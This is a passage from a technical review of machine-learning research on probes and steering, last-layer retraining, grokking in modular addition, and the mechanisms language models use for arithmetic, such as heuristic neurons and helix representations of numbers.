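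In other cases the features are only partly adequate. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture when texture and shape conflict, and the network that Kirichenko and colleagues tested followed shape in only 21.4 percent of such images. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0 percent, whereas training the whole network on those images gave 81.4 percent. On a 62-class task with satellite images from different regions of the world, Izmailov and colleagues reached at most 50 percent accuracy on the worst-performing group.

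Higher worst-group accuracy also does not prove that the readout has stopped using the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports results on skin-lesion photographs in which a patch was the shortcut. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 percent, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell substantially, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The paper questions whether retraining removed every unwanted feature from the predictions.

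### Readable early, with no detectable effect

Replacing the last layer is a less useful test in a language model, because many layers may process a representation before the model gives an answer. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) instead used probes and steering to study six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models available as checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages of training. Xun tested eight checkpoints of each size on four kinds of short task.

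Xun scored the probes by how often they ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. From the first checkpoint, at step 1,000 of 143,000, every probe scored at least 0.990. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the answers started at 0.524 on the same measure and reached 0.909 only at the last checkpoint.

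To test whether the models used the features the probes had found, Xun added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, the effect was within the range expected from random directions. In the other five, adding the probe's direction made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one. About two of 48 results would fall outside that range by chance, so these five are not strong evidence of an effect.

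The lack of effect in the other 43 is hard to interpret too. Xun used the simplest form of steering, at a single place in the network, to test directly whether a direction that is good for reading a concept is also good for changing the answer. Larger pushes had no more effect, which is evidence against the push having been too small. But the direction that best separates two classes need not be the one along which the network's activity differs between them, because a probe's weights also compensate for noise. A model could therefore use the concept and still respond little to a push along the probe's direction.

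The relative size of the push also changed during training. In the largest model, typical activity along the probe's direction was 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end of training, so adding 1 was a change of 26 times the usual size at first and less than half the usual size later. Xun interprets the growth as the model representing the concept more strongly while the readout does not use it, but a general increase in activity would look similar. For the two largest models, the measurement noise was also greater than the largest effect found at any size, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. A replication on OLMo 2, another open model family, gave results in the same direction but covered only two sizes, and Xun's preset rules limited its rating to "weak."

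The probes may succeed early because they detect simple differences in the input that the model did not have to learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) could read a simple input feature from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. Random weights mix up the input without erasing it. Xun's tasks contrast answer formats, and the prompts may differ in wording that a probe could pick up in the same way. Testing the probes on an untrained Pythia model would help settle this, but Xun's first checkpoint is at step 1,000.

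How strongly a network represents a feature is a poor guide to how much its output depends on that feature. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks to report both an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

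### Probes that detect the format

Format is a particular problem when each class of examples comes from a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to the language model Qwen3-14B. The benchmarks are supposed to test deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. A probe on a late layer identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent (chance is 33.3) after the researchers removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

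This does not establish the claim in the title. Each of the three types of reasoning question came from its own benchmark, so source and type of reasoning were the same variable. Removing whatever predicts the source also removes whatever predicts the type, so accuracy had to fall to chance whether or not the model represented reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may have removed a genuine signal. Their experiment does show that the original 100 percent accuracy is not evidence of such a signal. The number of options was not the only clue, because the probe remained nearly perfect on the two benchmarks that both had four options.

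They also tried steering the model from one type of reasoning toward another. Five of 20 random directions worked at least as well as the chosen one. But the test had at most 15 questions, so only a large difference would have shown up.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) altered features associated with relations such as synonymy, but measured the effect on a probe instead of on the model's output. They point out that this leaves open whether the model's own predictions depend on those features.

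### Training that changes the readout

Keeping the format constant removes one source of error but can introduce another. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six language models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," half of which were true. Laubrock scored the probes and the models' answers by how far apart they put the true and false statements, in standard deviations. A score of 0 is chance, a negative score means the order is reversed, and the maximum here was 4.54.

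Probes reached the maximum score in all six models before post-training. At that point, the answers from OLMo 2 and Apertus scored only 0.80 and −0.88, while those from two other models were already perfect. The OLMo 2 and Apertus scores rose to 3.36 and 4.54 after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Laubrock concludes that the models had combined each fact with the negation but did not use the result. The probe could score as well even if the models had not combined them. Every statement in the set contains a negation, so it is true exactly when the city and country do not belong together. A probe can therefore get a perfect score by detecting whether they match and reversing the answer.

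A second probe suggests that this is what happened. Laubrock trained it on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India," and applied it to the negated ones. Before post-training, the probe put true and false statements in the wrong order in both models, with scores of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 0.69 and 3.05. So the earlier models mainly represented whether city and country matched, which indicates truth only in plain statements. Fine-tuning appears to have changed how the model used what it already represented and also to have produced a more general representation of truth at the point where the model answers.

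Laubrock traced the change by copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the earlier one, one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. Copying the activations for the words after the statement at layer 16 of 32 was enough to repair both models' answers. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the statement at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encoded the statement, before the later layers turned it into an answer.

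A second task gives clearer evidence that training can point the readout at the wrong features. Laubrock asked the models whether German texts were by a person or an AI. Probes could tell, and so could classifiers that only counted words, but the models' answers were often close to chance or reversed. Post-training lowered their score by 0.34 on average. To find out what determined the answers, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of news articles. The judgments had correct labels in one version and random labels in another, with these results:

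| Texts in the test | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| News like the training articles | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the fourth, chat messages. Probes could still identify who wrote the chat messages about as well as before. Laubrock then applied a probe for news authorship, fitted to the model before fine-tuning, to the chats. Its scores were also reversed, and they correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. The scores of a classifier based on word counts in the news correlated at only 0.32 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels. That model's answers evidently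 followed features it already had before fine-tuning, which were valid for news but misleading for chats.

Using probes, Laubrock found no available general rule that training had left unused. In the models where Laubrock compared them, the direction that separated human from AI news pointed slightly away from the one that separated human from AI chats, and both directions were context-specific.

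### When general representations form

How well a probe transfers from one context to another depends on whether the concept has the same direction in both. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, call this alignment "abstraction". In their main example, a network receives red and blue squares and circles. For each color, the researchers take the average difference in activity between squares and circles, which gives two directions. The abstraction α is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

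Under simple assumptions about noise, a probe trained on red shapes misclassifies blue ones at a rate of about

Φ(−α*d* / 2σ)

where *d* is the distance between blue squares and blue circles, σ is the scatter along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *d* is four times σ, the error is 2 percent at α = 1, 12 percent at α = 0.6, 50 percent at α = 0 and 88 percent at α = −0.6.

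Laubrock's statements fit this scheme, with truth as the concept and plain or negated wording as the context. Suppose that a model represents truth along a direction **t** and the match between city and country along a direction **m**, at right angles to it. True and false plain statements then differ by **t** + **m**, and negated ones by **t** − **m**. The cosine between the two is

α = (|**t**|² − |**m**|²) / (|**t**|² + |**m**|²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |**m**|² / |**t**|²

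If the match is the stronger of the two, α is negative and the probe's answers reverse, as they did before post-training.

Yang and colleagues solved for how α changes during training in a linear network with one hidden layer. The ratio ν has one value for the inputs, ν*ₓ*, and another for the training targets, ν*ᵧ*. Training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ*)) / (1 + √(ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ*))

Suppose the match is nine times as strong as truth in the inputs. Then α ends at 1 if the targets depend on truth alone (ν*ᵧ* = 0) and at −0.2 if they also reflect the match with ν*ᵧ* = 0.25. Yang and colleagues note that ν*ᵧ* need not be small when a model learns to predict the next word, but that labels for a single concept bring it to zero. The effect of such labels would fit the improvement in Apertus and OLMo 2, since Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false in their fine-tuning data.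 This is only an analogy, because the formula describes a far simpler network.

A general representation can also fade during training. If ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ* is below 1 and α starts below its final value, α rises above that value and then declines. Smaller starting weights bring the peak arbitrarily close to 1 and keep α near it for longer. A network might therefore look perfectly abstract throughout a training run of ordinary length but become less abstract with longer training. This is consistent with Tsoy and Konstantinov's suggestion that features from the middle of training may work better on new data.

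Depth helps when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. When α is 0.2 in the inputs and 0.9 in the targets, the formula for deep linear networks gives a final value of 0.68 with one hidden layer and 0.86 with six. Yang and colleagues trained small image networks on colored shapes and confirmed that smaller starting weights raise the peak and greater depth raises the final value.

The theory leaves out two conditions that mattered in Waterbirds. In the theory, all four combinations of shape and color are equally common, so neither property is a shortcut for the other. The readout is also always the best one for the current features, apart from a penalty on large weights. The theory therefore describes when a general representation forms but cannot explain why a network that has one would fail to use it.

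Nonlinear layers make abstraction less certain. With the usual nonlinearity, targets that depend on one concept alone no longer guarantee an α of 1. Under some further symmetry assumptions, they guarantee this only if ν*ₓ* is at most 1, and if it is very large, α approaches −1. The nonlinearity also weakens the alignment in its output activations. Yang and colleagues tested this in the language model Gemma 4 by bypassing one nonlinearity near the end of the network. They tested 18 concepts, each a difference between two languages, such as English and Spanish, represented by 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre." For all 18, the direction from one language to the other became more consistent across word pairs. Probes for the concepts also generalized slightly better, with average accuracy rising by about one percentage point.

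## Modular addition: when a general rule replaces memorized answers

Most of the networks discussed so far were too large for anyone to read a general rule directly from their weights. Researchers have done this on a small arithmetic task, and followed how the rule developed during training. A network can also solve the training examples by memorizing them, which is the narrowest possible heuristic because it doesn't help with any other input. Networks typically memorize first, and under some conditions they later replace the memorized answers with the rule.

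Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and we subtract 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input shows that 50 comes after 49, so the network can only learn the order of the numbers from the sums in its training set.

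### A delayed jump in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation like this one and tested them on the rest. In their best-known run, they trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved little until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only after about a million steps, a delayed jump they called grokking.

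The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training set held roughly 25 to 30 percent of the table, each cut of 1 percent raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out parts of the table rose almost together. Networks can also fail to generalize even when the formula is short. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they only memorized within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when they trained on 95 percent of the table.

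### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after it has generalized. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the pairs for modulus 113, with strong weight decay. The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation:

1. It turns each number *a* into an angle, *A* = 360° × *ka*/113, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. The whole number *k* is the frequency. If *k* is 1, neighboring numbers are 3.19° apart, so 100 has an angle of 318.6° and 50 an angle of 159.3°.
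2. The attention and nonlinear layers combine the cosines and sines of the two angles *A* and *B* into those of their sum, using the identities cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*. In the example the sum is 477.9°, which is the same direction as 117.9°, the angle of 37. The circle takes care of the wrapping around.
3. For every candidate answer *c*, with angle *C*, the readout computes cos(*A* + *B* − *C*). This takes only a weighted sum of the two values from step 2. The result is 1 if *c* is correct and smaller otherwise.
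4. The readout adds up these results over several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the answer.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from the highest-scoring wrong ones. With *k* = 1, 37 would score 1, and 36 and 38 would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its two neighbors score about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the correct one and score 2.6.

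Interventions confirmed that the network uses this representation. Each of the five frequencies has a cosine and a sine, so the readout should depend on ten directions in the activity of the last hidden layer. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only the five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70 percent.

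Networks can also solve the task in other ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work that named this algorithm the "clock," found a variant called the "pizza," and showed that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. Large language models likewise use many partial rules for ordinary addition.

### The circuit grows while test accuracy is low

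A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one computation. To follow the rotation circuit through training, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier versions of the network and measured two losses. For one, they kept only the five frequencies in the output, which shows how well the circuit works by itself. For the other, they removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well the network can answer those pairs without the circuit. They divided training into three phases:

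| Phase | Epochs (passes through the data) | Loss with only the circuit | Training loss without the circuit | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the ordinary losses barely changed, but the training loss with the rotation circuit removed rose. This means that the network was coming to depend on the circuit even for pairs it had already memorized.

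*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the low test accuracy in this phase to noise from the memorized solution. The components that store the memorized answers also respond to unfamiliar pairs and raise the scores of wrong answers. Accuracy counts only the top-scoring answer, so it can stay low while the circuit grows and then jump once the circuit outweighs the noise.

This is another case in which a general representation is present before the network's answers reflect it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured the delay for addition modulo 31. At successive points in training, they fitted a new readout to the current features, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the remaining pairs. In all 20 runs, the new readout reached 90 percent accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own readout did. The training pairs were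 enough to fit it, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues needed held-out images to get the best results from a new readout on Waterbirds. The training method was unusual in that it rescaled its updates, as Muon does, and the length of each step did not depend on the size of the gradient, so the features could keep changing while the training loss varied by less than 8 percent.

### Weight norm and circuit efficiency

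The list already gives the right answer for every training pair, so it is not obvious why further training should replace it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the replacement to weight decay. With weight decay, training in effect minimizes

cross-entropy + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Once the answers are correct, larger weights still lower the cross-entropy, as in the max-margin account, but they raise the second term. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and a circuit is efficient if it produces large logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities) with a small norm. If the rule is more efficient than the list, gradient descent can lower the total by shifting weight from the list to the rule, even when the cross-entropy is already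 close to zero.

The penalty on weights can shrink the memorized list or remove it entirely, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. Suppose the rule adds *g* to the correct logit and the list adds *m*, and the list needs three times the norm to add the same amount. If output grows in proportion to the weights, the penalty is proportional to *g*² + 9*m*². For a fixed total logit, this is smallest at *g* = 9*m*, where the rule supplies 90 percent of the logit and the list supplies the rest. If each circuit has two layers, doubling all its weights quadruples its output. The penalty is then proportional to *g* + 9*m*, which is smallest when *m* = 0 and the list is gone. Varma and colleagues obtained both outcomes from a simple model of this kind.

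In the same model, grokking occurred only if the network also learned the rule more slowly than it memorized the answers. When it did both at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, so efficiency alone does not produce a delay.

The list needs a larger weight norm for each additional pair it stores, but the rule does not. Varma and colleagues checked this by training networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. With more pairs, these networks needed a larger norm to produce logits of a given size. In networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation circuit, the norm did not depend on the number of pairs. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which the list is more efficient and above which the rule is.

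This explanation predicts that a network that has already learned the rule should go back to memorizing if it then trains on a subset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they answered every pair correctly, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. The threshold was almost the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this because the strength of the decay does not change which circuit is more efficient. The network was already using the rule, and the rule was still correct for every remaining pair, so a missing or faulty representation cannot explain the return to memorizing.

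Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of that size. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, in one case 83 percent. Many others stayed at intermediate levels for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, so some of the six might have done the same with more time. The weight norm a solution requires can also help determine whether fine-tuning changes a model narrowly or generally.

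### Fixed features first, learned features later

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because networks can grok without it. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on 90 percent of the pairs for modulus 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm was rising. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that such cases leave their account incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself may have an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker.

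Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues attribute the delay to features that change little at first. If a network starts with large weights or its outputs are multiplied by a large constant, tiny relative changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data. In this "lazy" regime, the features stay close to their random starting values, and the network behaves like the fixed-kernel model described earlier. Random features can separate the training pairs but are poorly suited to modular addition, so accuracy on other pairs stays low. Later in training, the network enters the "rich" regime, where its features change and it generalizes.

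To test this, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues varied the constant that multiplies the network's output. A smaller constant forces larger changes in the weights, so feature learning starts sooner. In a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied, grokking weakened as the constant shrank and then disappeared, with test loss falling nearly as early as training loss. The explanation also covers an earlier result from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which produced grokking on images, text and molecules, where it does not normally occur, by controlling the size of the weights. According to Kumar and colleagues, large initial weights delay generalization because they keep the features nearly fixed.

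Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that a sharp switch occurs in a broad class of networks with large initial weights and weak weight decay. Suppose the weights start at a scale of α. Decay shrinks them to about αe^(−λ*t*) at time *t*, but their direction hardly changes, so the network still behaves like a fixed-kernel model. This lasts until the scale has dropped to around 1, at

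*t* ≈ (ln α)/λ

Soon afterward the network moves toward a max-margin solution. Raising the initial scale from 10 to 100 doubles the time before this shift, and doubling the weight decay halves it.

Without weight decay, their networks for modulus 97 still generalized, but gradually and extremely slowly. Test accuracy rose from about zero to 100 percent between roughly 10^100 and 10^10,000 units of training time. The researchers could reach such times only by taking larger and larger steps as the loss fell. Weight decay is therefore unnecessary for generalization in principle, but in this setup the networks did not generalize in a practical amount of time without it.

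The later solution can be worse. Lyu and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which training moved from a correct fixed-feature solution to an incorrect one. Test accuracy was perfect at first and then dropped sharply, which they called "misgrokking."

### Tests of the two accounts in 2025 and 2026

The initial size of the weights can determine whether grokking occurs. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) multiplied the initial weights by a constant and kept the data, network design and regularization the same. For modulus 113, grokking occurred once the constant reached about 0.4. Both accounts fit this result, because larger initial weights keep the features fixed for longer and also give weight decay more to remove.

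Measurements of a network's features provide evidence against a clean switch from memorized answers to a general rule. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured the features and the readout separately on modular addition with modulus 113 and on two other tasks. The features improved gradually from early in training, while the readout adapted faster and fitted the peculiarities of the training pairs. "Lazy" and "rich" learning are therefore better understood as differences in the relative speed of these two processes. The same measurements indicated that one reported case of grokking, on handwritten digits, was an artifact of an unsuitable training setup, which had damaged the features early on and made generalization look delayed.

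*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) supports the idea of a race between memorizing and generalizing. Networks well above the size needed to memorize their training set still generalized immediately instead of grokking. Larger networks memorized faster, and the paper examines whether the time a network needs to memorize random data and the time it needs to generalize can together predict when grokking begins.

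Several studies measured how weight decay affects the time networks take to grok. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to many runs. According to the formula, doubling the training data cuts this time by about 75 percent, doubling the weight decay cuts it by about 36 percent, and doubling the model's size cuts it by 17 percent. By the time a network generalized, its weight norm had typically shrunk to 0.42 of its value at memorization. The paper's data cannot establish its claim that networks below a minimum weight decay do not generalize however long they train, because it counted every run that took more than 150,000 steps as a failure. Power and colleagues' run without weight decay took about a million steps to generalize.

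*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks of several designs generalized at about the same average weight size. Changing the nonlinearity changed the time they took to reach that size by a factor of nearly seven, but hardly changed the size itself. A falling weight norm cannot have caused the jump to generalization in the network whose norm rose as it grokked, although the shared threshold looks like good evidence that shrinking weights cause it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise concludes that the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization is unclear.

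The accounts can be reconciled if weight decay matters partly because it makes the features change. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends at the fixed-feature solution and a slow phase that reduces the weight norm while the training data remain fitted. Weight decay can trigger or speed up the transition between them. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) also holds that weight decay induces feature learning. It reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. In its example runs, the network with the least decay only memorized, a second with more decay grokked, and a third with ten times more decay than the second fitted the training data and then lost the fit. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues got grokking for the same modulus without weight decay, but they trained on 90 percent of the pairs instead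 of 70, which may explain part of the difference.

Slow feature learning therefore seems to explain why the rule arrives late, while efficiency seems to explain why it replaces the memorized answers and why the outcome reverses with too little data. Neither account implies that the rule will last. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports "anti-grokking," a drop in test accuracy after very long training on unchanged data. In a test with handwritten digits, weight decay made the drop much smaller but did not prevent it.

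### Counting the cost in bits

Description length is a more general way to compare a list with a rule. Suppose someone has the training pairs and needs the answers in as few bits as possible. The message can list every answer, or describe a rule and then correct its mistakes. In this sense, the simplest explanation of the data is the one with the shortest total message.

With 113 possible answers, each entry in a list takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,830, so listing their training set takes about 26,000 bits. Listing the full table takes about 87,000. A correct rule takes a fixed number of bits, *K*, however many pairs it covers, so it is shorter than the list when there are more than *K*/6.82 pairs. As a line of computer code, the rule might take 300 bits, the same as a list of about 44 pairs. A network needs far more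 because it has to store angles for 113 unrelated symbols. If the critical size is near 1,500 pairs and the switch depends on description length, the network's version of the rule takes about 10,000 bits. That is only a rough comparison, since Varma and colleagues measured efficiency by weight norm rather than bits.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) estimated the complexity of networks on tasks like these more directly, by simplifying their weights and compressing the result with an ordinary file-compression program. Complexity was highest during memorization and fell as the networks generalized. Description length can thus help predict where training ends up, but not the path it takes. With 3,830 pairs, the rule is probably already a shorter description than the memorized answers, yet the network memorizes first and keeps those answers for thousands of epochs.

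Marty and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used the same trade-off to predict which features networks rely on. The total cost of a model *p* on *N* examples is

(bits to describe *p*) + *N* × (average bits per label, given *p*)

They estimated the first term from how quickly a network learns the feature when no other feature is informative. The longer its predictions remain worse than those of the fully trained network, the more bits the feature requires. Each feature's total bits form a straight line when plotted against *N*, and the network is predicted to choose the feature with the lowest line. The line's starting height matters most when there is little data, and its slope matters most when there is a lot.

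They tested this on colored digits, again with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. In one version, color matched the label in 75 percent of images and shape matched it in all of them. Relying on color takes about 0.81 bits per image because of its errors, while relying on shape takes more bits to learn but none per image afterward. Networks used color when the training set was small and shape when it was large, as with the list and the rule.

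In the second version, more data made the networks less reliable. The researchers changed 15 percent of the labels, so shape now predicted the wrong label for those images, and encoding the labels from shape took about 0.61 bits per image. The images came from two settings, and green meant a small digit in one and a large digit in the other. Color alone predicted nothing, but a pattern of pixels along the right edge identified the setting, so the pattern and color together predicted every label. Using them required learning 100 different patterns. At intermediate dataset sizes, networks relied on shape. With more data they switched to the patterns and color, which would not help in a new setting with unfamiliar patterns. For 10,000 images, the switch saves about 6,100 bits, enough to encode a long list of patterns.

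Across different levels of noise and numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. All the networks were small, and training stopped after three epochs without a clear improvement, so the experiments would have missed a switch as late as the one in grokking. More data favors the feature that predicts the training labels best, because the number of bits needed to describe a feature doesn't grow with the dataset. In modular addition that feature is the general rule, because it makes no errors and a more complex cue could not save any more bits.

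## Arithmetic in language models: many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, and sums make up a small part of that text. Many can add two- or three-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. They could be using one general procedure, like the rotation in the modular addition network, or a collection of rules that each cover some cases. Researchers have found evidence for both.

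### Finding the neurons and removing them

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B reads and writes every number of this size as a single token, the unit in which a model processes text, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one step.

To locate the circuit, they ran the model on one prompt, replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, the equals sign. The middle and late MLP layers, which process each position separately, produced the answer there. Probes could read the answer reliably only at that position, from layer 16 of 32 onward. By the researchers' measure, this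 circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance.

Each neuron in an MLP layer computes one activation and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the layer's output. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for correct answers. Many responded to recognizable properties of the problem:

- a number or result within a range (one neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of those results)
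- a particular remainder, such as 2 after division by 5
- a digit pattern, such as a 5 in the middle of the result
- two equal numbers
- in division, one of a few unrelated results

Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped by at least 60 percent with the prompts the rule covers. They matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons they examined for each operation to at least one rule. That figure alone is weak evidence, because they tested every neuron against many ranges, remainders and patterns.

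Removing neurons gave stronger evidence. When the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on problems the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. For each problem, removing neurons whose rules applied also reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number whose rules did not. The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics."

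Several rules of this kind can together identify a number even if none can do so alone. For example, the answer to 226 − 68 lies between 150 and 180, ends in 8, and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the range and the last digit, and of these only 158 has the right remainder. In the model, the rules add to the logits of the answers they favor instead of eliminating the others, so a wrong answer can still end up with the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support.

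### One sum traced through a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They approximated its MLP layers with more interpretable features, worked out which features influenced which others, and tested such connections by intervening in the original model.

The computation split into two paths. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a lookup feature for that pair, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the size estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct answer. Since 92 is closer to 95 than to 85, the two paths together give 95, and neither has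 to compute a carry.

The lookup feature covers a single pair of last digits, but the model uses it in many settings. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, in a column of costs, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In the citation, the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. A rule can therefore cover a narrow set of numbers and still be abstract in the sense that it works across formats and topics.

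When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It could describe this school method, which works for numbers of any length, but had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations in their training data, separately from learning to compute them. They also report getting satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this clear example may not be typical.

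### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The activity for a number *a* closely followed a weighted combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

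With only one period *T*, these quantities would trace a helix, circling as *a* increases along a line. A model can add numbers by rotating around such circles. On the circle with period 10, 36 has an angle of 216° and 59 has an angle of 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the angle of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the angle of 95.

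To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with a different first number and replaced the activity for that number with the fitted helix for *a*. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the answer for *a* by 7.21, while substituting the real activity for *a* raised it by 8.34. A nine-dimensional summary that assumed no particular shape raised it by 6.13. Removing only the helix did about as much damage as removing all the activity at that point.

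Kantamneni and Tegmark then divided GPT-J's computation into stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. They could not isolate the rotation. Finding a helix for the sum does not prove that the model rotated anything, because lookup rules would produce the same helix if they wrote their result in the model's usual format for numbers.

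### One mechanism at two levels?

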